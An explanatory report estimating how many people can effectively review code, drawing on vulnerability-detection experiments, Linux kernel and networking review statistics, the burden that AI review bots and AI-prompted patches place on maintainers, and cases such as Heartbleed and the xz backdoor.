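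More importantly, candidates earn the certificate by consistently writing clear code that follows Google's conventions. They aren't tested on finding faults in a program. The withdrawal function from earlier, which pays out correctly until two requests arrive together, has clear names and four lines that are easy to follow, so a readability reviewer might approve it once it had a comment and some tests. A good reviewer could notice the race condition, but that is mainly the job of the colleague who checks correctness, who doesn't need a certificate.

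Google says automatic tools could make many of the comments that readability reviewers make, leaving the reviewers free to consider whether an outsider could understand the code. Modern Descartes' *Readability*, an essay by a Google engineer, describes the occasional reviewer who is proud to be a "human code linter" (a linter is a program that checks code for style and common mistakes). The engineer is sympathetic to the system overall and credits it with making many colleagues much better engineers.

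Google studied whether readability certification was worth the trouble. Some engineers thought it had become a hazing ritual, and the teams in charge of C++ and Java promised to abolish it if the benefits were negligible. Certified authors got their changes through review faster, even after the researchers controlled for tenure at Google. They were also happier with the quality of their own code, and most engineers who finished the process found it worthwhile.

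None of these results measures bugs. Jaspan explains that researchers had proposed many measures of code quality but none really captured it, so Google asked engineers to rate their own code. That was reasonable, but it means that even this unusually careful study of a reviewing qualification doesn't show whether certified engineers catch more bugs.

### How many experienced reviewers are there?

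If developers with 16 or more years' experience review code at the same rate as Indian professionals in general, 2 to 3 million of them do so worldwide. The number may be higher, since teams often ask their most experienced members to do reviews.

Most of these people have probably spent their careers on ordinary code. In India, 46% of professional developers work on business applications, 35% on websites, and 18% (501,000 people) on system software, the category closest to kernels and compilers. Developers can work in more than one category. If experience is spread evenly across the categories, about 43,000 of the system software developers have 16 or more years of experience. If they review code at the usual rate, at least 29,000 of them do so.

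Even 29,000 is a large number for one country with a young workforce, and "system software" can mean a printer utility as well as a kernel. Someone who has worked on printer utilities for twenty years would be good at reviewing them, and might learn to review other software quickly. To find out how many of these millions of developers would notice a serious fault, researchers have to give them faulty code and count how many notice it.

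## How well do ordinary developers find serious faults?

In experiments, between 3% and 65% of developers noticed a planted vulnerability when nobody had told them to look for one. The share depended heavily on the vulnerability. Years of professional experience made no clear difference.

### A vacation program with a hole in it

SQL injection, the fault in the shop search described earlier, is one of the best-known vulnerabilities. To see whether developers notice it, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, had 146 people review a change to a program that manages employees' vacations. The change was about 140 lines of Java, a popular programming language. Most participants had at least three years' professional experience, and the researchers told them only that the study was about improving code review.

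Eighty participants received a version with an SQL injection fault, and the other 66 received one that accepted a number from the user without checking that it was within valid limits. If such a program subtracts the days off an employee requests from the days they have left, a request for minus five days adds five. Both versions make the mistake of trusting whatever the user types, and both included all the code a reviewer needed to spot it.

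After the first review, the researchers revealed that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let people who had missed it look again.

| Fault | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

The warning helped almost half of the people who had missed the SQL injection, but only about one in seven of those who had missed the unchecked number. Braz and colleagues think this is because developers already know the SQL injection attack from textbooks and even a web comic. One participant called the fault "literally school example of SQL Injection". With the unchecked number, reviewers have to invent the attack themselves. Reviewers of expert code will probably have the same difficulty, because they often have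 to work out failures that no textbook describes.

The change also contained an ordinary bug, which made the program go wrong in an unusual case. Only 76 of the 146 participants (52%) found it, so the difficulty isn't limited to security. People who found the bug weren't significantly more likely to find the vulnerability. This doesn't support the idea that some people are good at finding faults of every kind, though a sample this small could miss a modest link.

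### What happens when reviewers know what to look for

In a second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps to tell reviewers to look for security problems. The researchers gave 150 developers a 160-line change that lets people register for a website and contained two planted vulnerabilities. When a database command failed, the program copied the command into a log file, along with the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also stored passwords scrambled with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

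The researchers did not mention security to 33 of the participants. They asked the other 117 to look for security problems, and gave 76 of those one of two checklists. One had 22 questions, and the other had only seven, all relevant to this change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
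| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the long checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |
| Everyone | 150 | 55 (37%) | 80 (53%) |

The totals of 37% and 53% overstate how well developers find serious faults, because more than three quarters of those tested knew they were looking for security problems. Results in everyday review are probably closer to the first row. When Braz and Bacchelli asked 182 reviewers an open question about what they focus on, only 9 mentioned security.

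The checklists made no significant difference. Among people who had a checklist but still missed the use of MD5, the most common explanation was lack of knowledge, and one person decided during the review that MD5 was a good choice. A checklist can remind a reviewer to check the scrambling method, but the reviewer still has to know which methods are broken.

Braz and colleagues report that developers who were looking for security problems were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. The figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of finding a fault are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it. If a reviewer starts with a 20% chance, multiplying the odds by eight gives:

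```
starting odds:     20% / 80% = 0.25
eight times that:  0.25 × 8  = 2
as a probability:  2 / (1 + 2) = 67%
```

If the chance of success starts at 20%, it slightly more than triples. It can't become eight times as high, because that would be 160%. In the experiment, counting both faults together, the success rate rose from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as high.

The published counts imply that 43 of the 117 people who were looking for security problems (37%) found both faults, and that none of the other 33 did.

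### Do experience and training help?

In both experiments, the researchers estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Neither years as a professional developer nor years of using Java had a significant effect. People who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code were better at finding the faults in the vacation program, and so were people who often reviewed code. In the registration experiment, people who said they thought about vulnerabilities while coding were better at noticing the password in the log, as were people who spent longer on the review. Neither factor had a significant effect on noticing MD5.

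Participants who had taken security courses were more likely to find the SQL injection, but the courses had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Each experiment had about 150 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from training or experience.

Years in the job may also be too crude a measure of experience. The one person who noticed the password in the log without prompting worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. A developer could work for twenty years without gaining that kind of experience.

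Braz and colleagues cite a third experiment as evidence that manual security review is not very effective. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Some were SQL injections, and others let an attacker run code in another user's browser or trick the browser into sending a request the user never intended. Nobody found all seven. More experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective, and people who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some reviewers may therefore have seemed more skilled partly because they were more willing to report a possible problem.

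### Faults that passed review in a real project

Experiments can't show how reviewers perform when they know the code and have to live with the result. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied real reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system built around the Chromium browser. They searched 404,878 reviews for security-related words, checked the matches by hand, and found 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security fault. They then traced 239 security faults that the project had fixed later to the changes that introduced them, and found 374 reviews in which reviewers had approved those changes.

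It is tempting to divide 516 by the total of 890 and conclude that reviewers catch 58% of security faults. But the researchers collected the two groups in different ways, and faults that nobody has discovered yet are in neither. The comparison between kinds of fault is more useful:

| Kind of fault | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
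| Failing to release memory or another resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Failing to control access | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |
| Failing to verify that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch faults they can recognise from a few lines, and to miss those that require running the code or understanding more of the program. A reviewer can memorise the names of dangerous functions, but may have to follow a piece of memory through several files to see that the program uses it after releasing it.

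The result for race conditions is surprising, because finding them usually requires that kind of wider understanding. Paul and colleagues infer that Chromium OS developers have adequate expertise in multithreaded code. That may well be true, but the method also favours this result. A race that a reviewer misses is hard to trigger, so it is less likely to be discovered later and counted as a miss.

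The more reviews a person had done across the project, the less likely they were to catch a security fault. Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers may be tired or hurried, or that finding security faults takes a special skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't build. The most experienced reviewers might also get the hardest changes, which would make them look worse than they are. But reviewers who had taken part in a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a fault in it.

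Real reviewers may also spend little time on security. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium concerned possible security faults.

### How much do programmers differ?

Many developers believe that the best programmers are ten or more times as good as the worst. The belief owes a lot to an experiment that Sackman, Erikson and Grant described in 1968 in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*. Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, wrote and debugged two programs, one to solve algebraic equations and one to find a path through a maze. The researchers wanted to know whether people debug faster when they work directly at a terminal than when they hand in a job and wait two hours for the result, but the differences between individuals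 impressed them more. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. A written test of programming knowledge didn't predict how well these experienced programmers performed.

The ratio isn't a fair comparison because the two programmers worked under different conditions. According to an account in Communications of the ACM, the one who took 170 hours wrote in machine language and had to wait for results, while the one who took 6 hours used a higher-level language at a terminal. Dickey pointed out in *Programmer variability* (1981) that only eight of the twelve programmers already knew the higher-level language.

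Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, recalculated the 28 to 1 ratio between the slowest and fastest people. It falls to 14 to 1 if people who worked at terminals and people who had to wait are each compared only within their own group, and to 9.5 to 1 if those who used machine language are also left out. Prechelt also objected to comparing the best person with the worst, because a large enough group will always contain someone extremely slow.

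Prechelt then gathered working times for 614 people from a range of later experiments and found that the typical member of the slower half of each group usually took about twice as long as the typical member of the faster half. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) applies a similar comparison to data that Prechelt published in 2000. Among people who wrote the same program in Java, the times ranged from 3.8 to 63 hours, a ratio of 17 to 1, but the ratio between the 75th and 25th percentiles was only about 2.5 to 1. Professional developers may vary more, because most people in Prechelt's larger collection were students with similar training.

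These are differences in speed, which may not reflect differences in reviewing ability. The review tasks in Prechelt's data showed unusually small differences in time. Prechelt attributes this to reviewers being able to stop whenever they like, so that differences in ability show up mostly in the quality of the review. (Some of the experiments also recommended a reading speed.) A slow programmer eventually finishes the program, but a reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is broken won't discover it by reading the code for twice as long. Two developers can therefore be almost equally productive even though only one of them can review a given kind of code well.

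### Would several reviewers do better?

If one reviewer often misses a fault, the obvious remedy is to add more. Suppose each reviewer has a probability *p* of finding it. A single reviewer misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and if *n* reviewers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

In the registration experiment, 21% of the reviewers who received no security instructions noticed the use of MD5. Three such reviewers would all miss it with probability 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 49%, leaving a 51% chance that somebody notices. The same calculation for other faults gives:

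| Fault and instructions | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the log, nothing about security | 3% | 9% | 26% | Almost 100 |
| MD5, nothing about security | 21% | 51% | 91% | 13 |
| Password in the log, told to look for security problems | 46% | 84% | Over 99% | 5 |
| SQL injection, nothing about security | 65% | 96% | Over 99% | 3 |

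By this arithmetic, a group of five people looking for security problems is about as likely to notice the password in the log as a group of almost 100 who aren't. A project with a few ordinary reviewers could catch most SQL injection faults and still nearly always miss a less familiar fault.

The real figures will usually be worse, because reviewers aren't independent. Colleagues learn from each other and often attend the same training. As an extreme case, suppose that everybody in one team out of five knows about MD5, and nobody in the other four does. A reviewer picked at random has a 20% chance of noticing the fault. The formula gives ten reviewers an 89% chance, but if all ten come from the same team, their chance is still 20%.

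Averages can mislead in a similar way, even when reviewers miss faults independently of one another. Without security instructions, the success rate for the two faults in the registration program averaged 12%. From that average, the formula gives a 73% chance that at least one of ten reviewers will find a given fault. Applying it to each fault separately gives 26% for one and 91% for the other, an average of about 59%. This is lower because extra reviewers mostly find the easier fault again. Adding reviewers doesn't help with a fault that none of those available could recognise.

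Reviewers may also try less hard if they expect someone else to catch the problem. One participant who missed the use of MD5 had assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

Linus's Law, a saying among open-source developers, holds that "many eyes make all bugs shallow". Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) took it as the starting point for a study of Chromium, *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*. According to Braz and colleagues' summary of the field, several studies have linked more reviewers to better security, but the Chromium results contradict them. In Chromium OS, the number of reviewers had no significant effect on whether a review caught a security fault. This could happen even if each reviewer helped, because a project might assign extra reviewers to its riskiest changes. But the result gives little reason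 to think that a project can make up for missing expertise by adding reviewers.

More reviewers also raise more false alarms. Someone has to decide which reports describe real faults, and for expert code, that person needs to be a capable reviewer.

### Were the experiments too hard?

The participants in the two online experiments read unfamiliar code, and missing a fault had no consequences. They weren't paid, although the researchers gave five dollars to charity for each completed review. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that people are more attentive when the stakes are higher. The Chromium OS results suggest that familiarity with a file helps. A developer reviewing a colleague's change to a program they both maintain would probably do better than the participants in the experiments.

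In other ways, the experiments were easier than real work. The changes were short and self-contained, and reviewers could see all the evidence on one page. The participants were also unusually persistent, since only 150 of the 522 people who opened the registration experiment completed a valid review. They were presumably more interested in code review than those who gave up.

Braz and colleagues chose the two faults in the registration program partly because they were common, and two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both. Fifteen people couldn't find an SQL injection even after learning that the code contained a vulnerability, and one of them wrote, "I didn't know that this was a vulnerability." Low stakes might explain why someone skims a change, but they don't explain these failures. The developers hired to review the web application also missed some security faults,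 although they were being paid to look for them.

Developers probably miss many well-known faults because they aren't looking for them, since telling people to look for security problems roughly tripled the share who noticed MD5. But about 38% of those told to look still missed it, and the reason they gave most often was lack of knowledge.

If the world's 12 to 14 million code reviewers did as well as the participants who were looking for security problems, 4 to 5 million of them would find both faults in the registration program. This estimate is very rough because the participants were volunteers, not a random sample. It also applies only to finding two common faults in 160 lines of web code, and far fewer people could do the same in a kernel or a cryptographic library.

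## How many systems engineers can review core infrastructure code?

A few hundred people do most of the code review for the Linux kernel. For any one part of it, such as networking, the number is closer to a dozen.

Core infrastructure is software that a lot of other software depends on, such as the kernel, databases, compilers and cryptographic libraries. The kernel is the easiest to study because its developers publicly record who wrote, reviewed and accepted each change. Companies rarely publish similar records for their own code.

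### From patch to release

A kernel developer emails a patch to a public mailing list for the relevant part of the kernel. Anyone on the list can object or suggest improvements, and the developer usually sends a revised version. Once the maintainer of that part is satisfied, they add the patch to their own copy of the kernel's code. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, merges the maintainers' copies into the official version during a two-week merge window. Several weeks of testing and fixing follow before the release.

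Torvalds can't closely read every change to the Linux kernel. The 6.19 release contained 14,344 changes after a 70-day cycle, or about 205 a day. For most patches, a maintainer or an earlier reviewer therefore does the last detailed check.

The people who handle a patch add tags to its description. A simple set might look like this, with notes in brackets:

```
Signed-off-by: Mei       (wrote the patch)
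Reviewed-by:   Tomas     (read it and knows of no reason to reject it)
Signed-off-by: Ruth      (accepted it as maintainer)
```

Signed-off-by is mainly a legal statement. By adding it, Mei and Ruth each vouch that they have the right to pass the code on under the kernel's licence. Maintainers add the tag when they accept a patch, so LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, uses sign-offs by people other than the patch's author to identify the first-level maintainers.

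Tomas's Reviewed-by tag is a technical statement that he examined the patch, told Mei about any problems, and now thinks the kernel should include it, but it doesn't guarantee that the patch works.

Both tags are imperfect records of review. Ruth may have read every line without adding a Reviewed-by tag, because her sign-off already shows that she accepted the patch. Tomas may have added his tag after only skimming the patch.

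### How many people approve changes?

LWN's editor, Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counts 2,141 developers who contributed to that release, which came out in February. Reviewed-by tags appear on 56% of the patches. The sign-offs by people other than the author are much more concentrated than the authorship:

| Who signed off | Patches by others | Share of these sign-offs |
|---|---|---|
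| Jakub Kicinski | 991 | 7.5% |
| Mark Brown | 946 | 7.2% |
| Andrew Morton | 584 | 4.4% |
| Alex Deucher | 478 | 3.6% |
| Greg Kroah-Hartman | 406 | 3.1% |
| The next 15 people | 2,804 | 21% |
| Everyone else | About 6,900 | 53% |

The top 20 people gave 47% of the sign-offs on patches that others wrote (6,209 of roughly 13,100). So they approved nearly half of those patches, though this is slightly imprecise because a patch that passes through two maintainers can have two such sign-offs.

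There are also fewer of these sign-offs than patches, so at least 1,200 patches must have had none, most likely because maintainers were adding their own work. Someone else may still have reviewed those patches.

The table also sets a minimum for the number of approvers. The person in twentieth place signed off 121 patches, so nobody further down can have signed off more than that:

```
6,900 remaining sign-offs / 121 = just over 57
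```

At least 58 more people must have approved patches, so the total is at least 78. The true number is surely higher, since most of them will have approved far fewer than 121 patches.

Not all of this is expert code. Corbet is in the top 20 because he maintains the kernel's documentation. Kuninori Morimoto, the most prolific author in 6.19, contributed 459 changes, mostly reorganising the code for sound hardware. A reviewer who has understood the first twenty patches of a reorganisation can probably review the next twenty quickly, while a single patch to the code that shares memory between programs could take longer than all of them.

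### How many people review them?

Reviewing is more widely shared than approving. The 16 most active reviewers of Linux 6.19 gave only about 21% of the Reviewed-by tags. Charles Keepax gave the most, 310, mostly on sound drivers. That is more than four a day during the development cycle. Only four of the 16 were also among the top 20 approvers.

That leaves about 8,700 tags from everyone else. The sixteenth most active reviewer gave 105, so at least 83 more people must have reviewed patches, and a total of 100 is a safe minimum. If the others averaged 20 tags each, or one every three or four days, there would be about 435 of them. If they averaged 10, there would be about 870, but many of them would be reviewing less than one patch a week.

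The number of people who regularly review kernel code therefore seems to be a few hundred, which is between a tenth and a quarter of the number who write it.

The number of authors has risen quickly since then:

| Release | Date | Changes | Developers | First-time developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.16 | July 2025 | 14,639 | 2,057 | 310 |
| 6.19 | February 2026 | 14,344 | 2,141 | 333 |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 14,251 | 2,362 | 489 |
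| 7.3 | October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 807 |

The first row comes from Corbet's *Some 6.16 development statistics* (2025). Corbet's *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026) reports that 54% of patches had a Reviewed-by tag, slightly lower than in 6.19. Vaughan-Nichols's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (2026) reports the figures for 7.3, the newest release.

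Between 6.19 and 7.3, the number of developers rose by 880, or 41%, and the number of changes rose by 31%. First-time contributors account for only 474 of the additional developers, so more than a third must have contributed before. But a person can return with a second small fix without being ready to review anyone else's work.

Corbet suspects that many newcomers to the 7.0 kernel used AI tools to find bugs and write patches they would have struggled to produce alone, but stresses that this is guesswork. Only 31 changes in that release carried a tag showing that a coding tool had helped, and many contributors were leaving the tag off. The kernel project has since stopped requiring the tag, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026).

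### The dozen people who review networking

The kernel's networking code moves data between programs and network hardware. Faults in it can be serious because some of it handles data from strangers on the internet. Kicinski, who approved more patches than anyone else in 6.19, is one of its maintainers and publishes statistics on who takes part in the networking mailing list.

*netdev development stats for 7.1* (Kicinski, 2026) counted 874 people on the netdev mailing list for the 7.1 release, 12% more than for 6.18. Messages rose 21%, to 318 a day. The number of changes the core networking maintainers accepted rose only 1.6%, to 1,531, so they were handling more discussion for almost the same amount of finished code.

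The busiest reviewers were:

| Reviewer | Change sets reviewed |
|---|---|
| Jakub Kicinski | 48 |
| Simon Horman | 31 |
| Andrew Lunn | 13 |
| Paolo Abeni | 11 |
| Eric Dumazet | 10 |
| Kuniyuki Iwashima | 7 |
| Russell King | 7 |
| Ranks 8 to 15 | 3 to 5 each |

A change set is a patch or a series of patches posted together. The numbers are almost certainly weekly averages. They can't be daily, because the top 15 reviewers in a parallel ranking by messages have a combined 342, and the whole list received only 318 messages a day. They can't be totals for the nine-week cycle either. Kicinski also calculates a review score, which is roughly the number of patches a person reviewed minus the number they posted, and Kicinski's own score was 769. Reaching that score by reviewing 48 change sets would require a very long average series.

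On that reading, Kicinski reviewed almost ten change sets every working day, and Horman about six. Together they did about half of the top 15's reviews, and the top five did 73%. Reviewing about three change sets a week was enough to rank among the 15 busiest reviewers of the Linux kernel's networking code.

The networking list has 874 participants, but fewer than 2% of them are in that top 15. If those 15 all stopped, the rest would include plenty of people who know one driver or one protocol very well, but it isn't obvious that many of them could judge a change to the code that all the drivers share.

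Networking accounts for roughly a tenth of the kernel's changes. If the rest of the kernel had as many regular reviewers per change, the total would be about 150. The Reviewed-by tags suggest a somewhat higher number, perhaps because reviewing is less concentrated outside networking. Drivers for phone chips, for example, have their own reviewers.

### Fewer changes get an outside reviewer

Someone from a different company than the author reviewed only 42.9% of the networking changes in 7.1, the lowest share Kicinski has recorded.

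This is a stricter measure than review coverage, the share of changes reviewed by anyone other than the author. If an Intel engineer writes a driver and an Intel colleague reviews it, the change counts towards review coverage but not towards the 42.9%. The stricter rule makes sense because the colleague may know the hardware better than anyone outside Intel, but probably shares the author's deadline and assumptions.

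Some of the remaining 57.1% of changes had a reviewer from the same company, and a maintainer presumably looked at all of them before accepting them. But a maintainer who is the only outside reader has no second opinion to rely on.

In *More development statistics*, an essay from around the 6.4 release in 2023, Kicinski reported that the share of directly applied networking patches with review tags had risen from about 30% to 65%. The essay tentatively credits some of this rise to publishing statistics that recognise reviewers as well as authors. The 42.9% figure follows a stricter rule than the 65% figure, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much review has declined. The 2026 decline is relative to earlier figures under the same stricter rule.

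### What AI review bots do to maintainers

One response to a shortage of reviewers is to let AI systems read the patches first. The networking maintainers introduced a review bot during the 7.0 cycle, which used instructions written by the kernel developer Chris Mason. They tried to stop it from reporting problems that existed before the patch.

A second system, Sashiko, arrived in the following cycle. It seemed to Kicinski much better at finding bugs, but most of the bugs it found had nothing to do with the patch under review. It also gave low-confidence warnings, which can help an author who is still working on a patch. But once the patch reaches the mailing list, a maintainer has to decide whether each warning is a reason to reject the patch.

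As a result, Kicinski estimated, maintainers were spending about half their time trying to disprove AI reviews.

A false warning can take more work to review than a true one. Suppose a bot warns that two threads might change the same counter at once. A maintainer can confirm a true warning by finding one sequence of steps that goes wrong, but to dismiss a false one, they have to check that the kernel holds the right lock everywhere it changes the counter. Only the capable reviewers the bot was supposed to help can do this.

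The bot's reviews were also public immediately. Some authors rushed to post new versions of their patches in response, often with changes based on incorrect advice. The maintainers then had to review those versions too. Patches went through 10% more revisions on average than in 6.18.

The estimate of half is one maintainer's impression, not a measurement, formed during an exceptionally busy period and given in a passage that Kicinski calls a "rant". If it is about right, the bots had the same immediate effect on human reviewing as losing half of the maintainers, though they also found real bugs. Kicinski said this wasn't a criticism of the tools, and thought that many of the problems would shrink if the models did more research before commenting. But the existing instructions already used up the whole budget for running them.

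Six months later, the maintainers were using several of the most advanced AI models to help review patches. Vaughan-Nichols reports that Kicinski, writing about the 7.3 cycle, said they were still "completely overwhelmed" and the models could "only do so much". Between a third and a half of the 648 networking patches waiting for the next release looked like low-priority fixes and cleanup prompted by AI.

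Torvalds has taken a calmer view of the volume. In August, he attributed the large number of late fixes to reviews by AI tools and called the bigger updates a "new normal", according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026). By November, he thought the volume might have peaked, as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports. A release can go smoothly for Torvalds even when the maintainers below him are badly overworked.

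### Why don't more kernel developers review?

Writing a patch usually does more for a developer's career than reviewing one. Kicinski recalls in *More development statistics* that managers were noticeably pleased when a routine code reorganisation put Kicinski among the kernel's ten most active authors. Developers generally agree that patch counts are a poor measure of someone's work, but they are easy to show to a manager, while a reviewer who prevents a bad change has less to show.

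The networking maintainers now try to give companies a reason to review code. Kicinski sorts incoming patches partly by the review score of the author's employer, and a negative score can delay a review by up to two days. A company that wants its driver accepted quickly therefore has to let some of its engineers review other companies' work. The incentive may produce more reviews without making them better, since an engineer can improve the score by approving easy patches.

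Some companies already do more than their share of reviewing. Bootlin, a French firm that specialises in Linux for embedded devices, contributed 116 changes to Linux 7.1 and reviewed or merged 137 patches by other people, according to Bootlin's *Linux 7.1 was released* (2026).

Experience is a harder problem. Kicinski's essay breaks down the people on the networking list by the time since their first contribution to the kernel. These are the totals for one release cycle in 2023:

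| Time since first contribution | Reviewers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 14 (4%) | 78 (19%) |
| 1 to 10 years | 175 (46%) | 210 (50%) |
| Over 10 years | 190 (50%) | 129 (31%) |

Half of the reviewers had been around for more than ten years. Learning to review may take less time than that, since someone who started reviewing after three years and never left would eventually be counted in the same group. But very few reviewers were in their first year, compared with almost a fifth of authors. The 379 reviewers include anyone who commented on a few patches, so they are a much broader group than the 15 who do most of the work.

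New authors therefore add to existing reviewers' work immediately and can reduce it only later, if at all. More than a third of the people who first contributed between 2019 and 2022 never appeared in another release. Kicinski says newcomers need much more hand-holding. On the networking list, the number of people who had never had a patch accepted, or had their first accepted less than three months earlier, rose from 109 in the 6.18 cycle to 168 in the 7.1 cycle.

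Some code has no expert willing to review it. Newcomers with AI tools were sending plausible fixes for 20-year-old networking code that no current maintainer was interested in or felt responsible for. To judge such a fix, a maintainer first has to work out what the old code was supposed to do, perhaps for hardware that hardly anyone still owns. That work helps little with later reviews, because the next fix may be to a different piece of abandoned code.

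Reviewers can also get tired of reviewing. In November 2026, Lorenzo Stoakes, a leading reviewer of the Linux kernel's memory-management code, stepped down from that role. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (2026) attributes the decision to the volume of poor AI-written patches and a lack of people to deal with them. Stoakes complained that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much".

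Memory management controls which program can use which part of the computer's memory, and few parts of the kernel are harder to review. Stoakes no longer reviews that code but can presumably read it as well as before, so the number of people who could review it has not changed.

### Are other projects any different?

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has only about 30 committers, the people with permission to add changes to its code. This figure isn't directly comparable with the number of people who review Linux patches, because many PostgreSQL contributors review changes without being committers. Still, every change needs a committer who is willing to take responsibility for it.

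OpenSSL, the cryptographic library, had even fewer in 2014, with one full-time developer and a handful of volunteers, although a large part of the world's websites relied on it. That year, researchers disclosed a vulnerability called Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and secret keys from the memory of web servers.

The fault was a simple missing check on the length of a message. A computer could send OpenSSL a short message, state a much greater length, and request the message back. OpenSSL used the stated length, so its reply contained the short message followed by whatever came next in memory. A volunteer had written the code in 2011, and an experienced member of the project reviewed it before accepting it. Neither noticed the missing check, and the fault remained in released versions for about two years.

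Failure to check input is also among the faults that reviewers in the Chromium OS study missed more often than they caught. The OpenSSL reviewer knew the code as well as almost anyone in the world. A small group of experts can therefore be the best reviewers available and still be too few to check the code reliably.

### The engineer who noticed the xz backdoor

In early 2024, Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, was running speed tests and needed the computer to be otherwise idle, but failed attempts to log in over SSH, the usual way to control a server remotely, were using a surprising amount of processor time. Each took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

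Freund traced the delay to xz, a set of tools for compressing data. On some versions of Linux, the program that handles SSH logins loads the xz library indirectly. Somebody had added a backdoor to the library that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. Freund published the discovery on 29 March 2024, when the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but few of the stable versions that most servers use.

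A maintainer using the name Jia Tan put the malicious code in xz. Lasse Collin had looked after the project largely alone for years. Tan sent useful patches for more than two years, gained Collin's trust, and received authority to publish releases. Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packages Tan released but not in the project's public repository, so someone who carefully reviewed every change in the repository would never have seen the script.

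The case gives little support to the idea that enough people are reading open-source code. Freund noticed a half-second delay while doing something else, and another engineer might easily have ignored it. But the case does show that a person can find an extremely well-hidden fault without belonging to any group that a headcount would include. Freund didn't review code for xz and, in the announcement, mentioned not being a security researcher.

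### Who is missing from the public record?

The kernel's statistics do include many company employees. Corbet identified 227 employers behind the 6.19 release, and developers known to be working without an employer contributed only 3.9% of its changes. Employees of Meta, Google, Intel and Arm gave 40% of the sign-offs on other people's patches.

They leave out engineers who work on private code. Microsoft and Apple have their own kernels, for example, and large cloud companies, banks and makers of network equipment maintain core software that outsiders never see. Some of these engineers could probably review Linux patches after some study. Others may already know the Linux code well from adapting it for their employers, but never post to a public list.

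There is no good way to count these engineers. If Linux has about 300 regular reviewers, and private companies together have ten times as many people of similar ability working on comparable code, the worldwide total is about 3,300. The multiplier of ten is a guess. A multiplier of three would give a total of 1,200, and thirty would give 9,300.

Even the highest of these estimates is well below the 29,000 experienced system software developers who probably review code in India alone. Most people in that larger group have never had to find a fault in a kernel, though some would be good at it. The smaller number is an estimate of how many people already do such work, and it may include some whose reviews aren't very good, since a Reviewed-by tag doesn't show what the reviewer would have missed.

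A worldwide total also makes reviewers look more interchangeable than they are. Stoakes's replacement has to understand how Linux manages memory, and an expert on Apple's kernel or on PostgreSQL would need time to learn that. When a difficult patch arrives this week, only people who already know that part of the code and have time to read it can review it. In networking, that is some fraction of about 15 people.

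## How many security auditors can find flaws by reading code?

Probably between 2,500 and 10,000 people can find serious vulnerabilities in unfamiliar code by reading it. Nobody counts them directly, so the range depends on guesses about how many are missing from existing lists. For any one program, far fewer people can tell whether a reported vulnerability is real. The widely used program curl had seven such people in 2025, and AI tools have since produced more reports than they can comfortably handle.

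A security auditor is a specialist who looks for vulnerabilities in software. Kernel reviewers mostly read changes as they arrive, but an auditor is often an outsider who reads an existing program and reports only on its security.

### Most security workers never audit code

ISC2, a non-profit association that certifies security workers, estimated the world's cybersecurity workforce at 5.5 million in *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024). This workforce is about a quarter the size of JetBrains' count of professional developers. ISC2 left the estimate out of its next study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), because respondents had come to see the skills shortage as a bigger problem than the lack of staff.

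The workforce figure includes people for whom security is only part of the job. For the 2021 edition, ISC2 surveyed people who spent at least 25% of their time on security work, according to Security Magazine's *Closing the cybersecurity workforce gap* (2021). A network administrator who spends a day and a half each week looking after the firewall would qualify.

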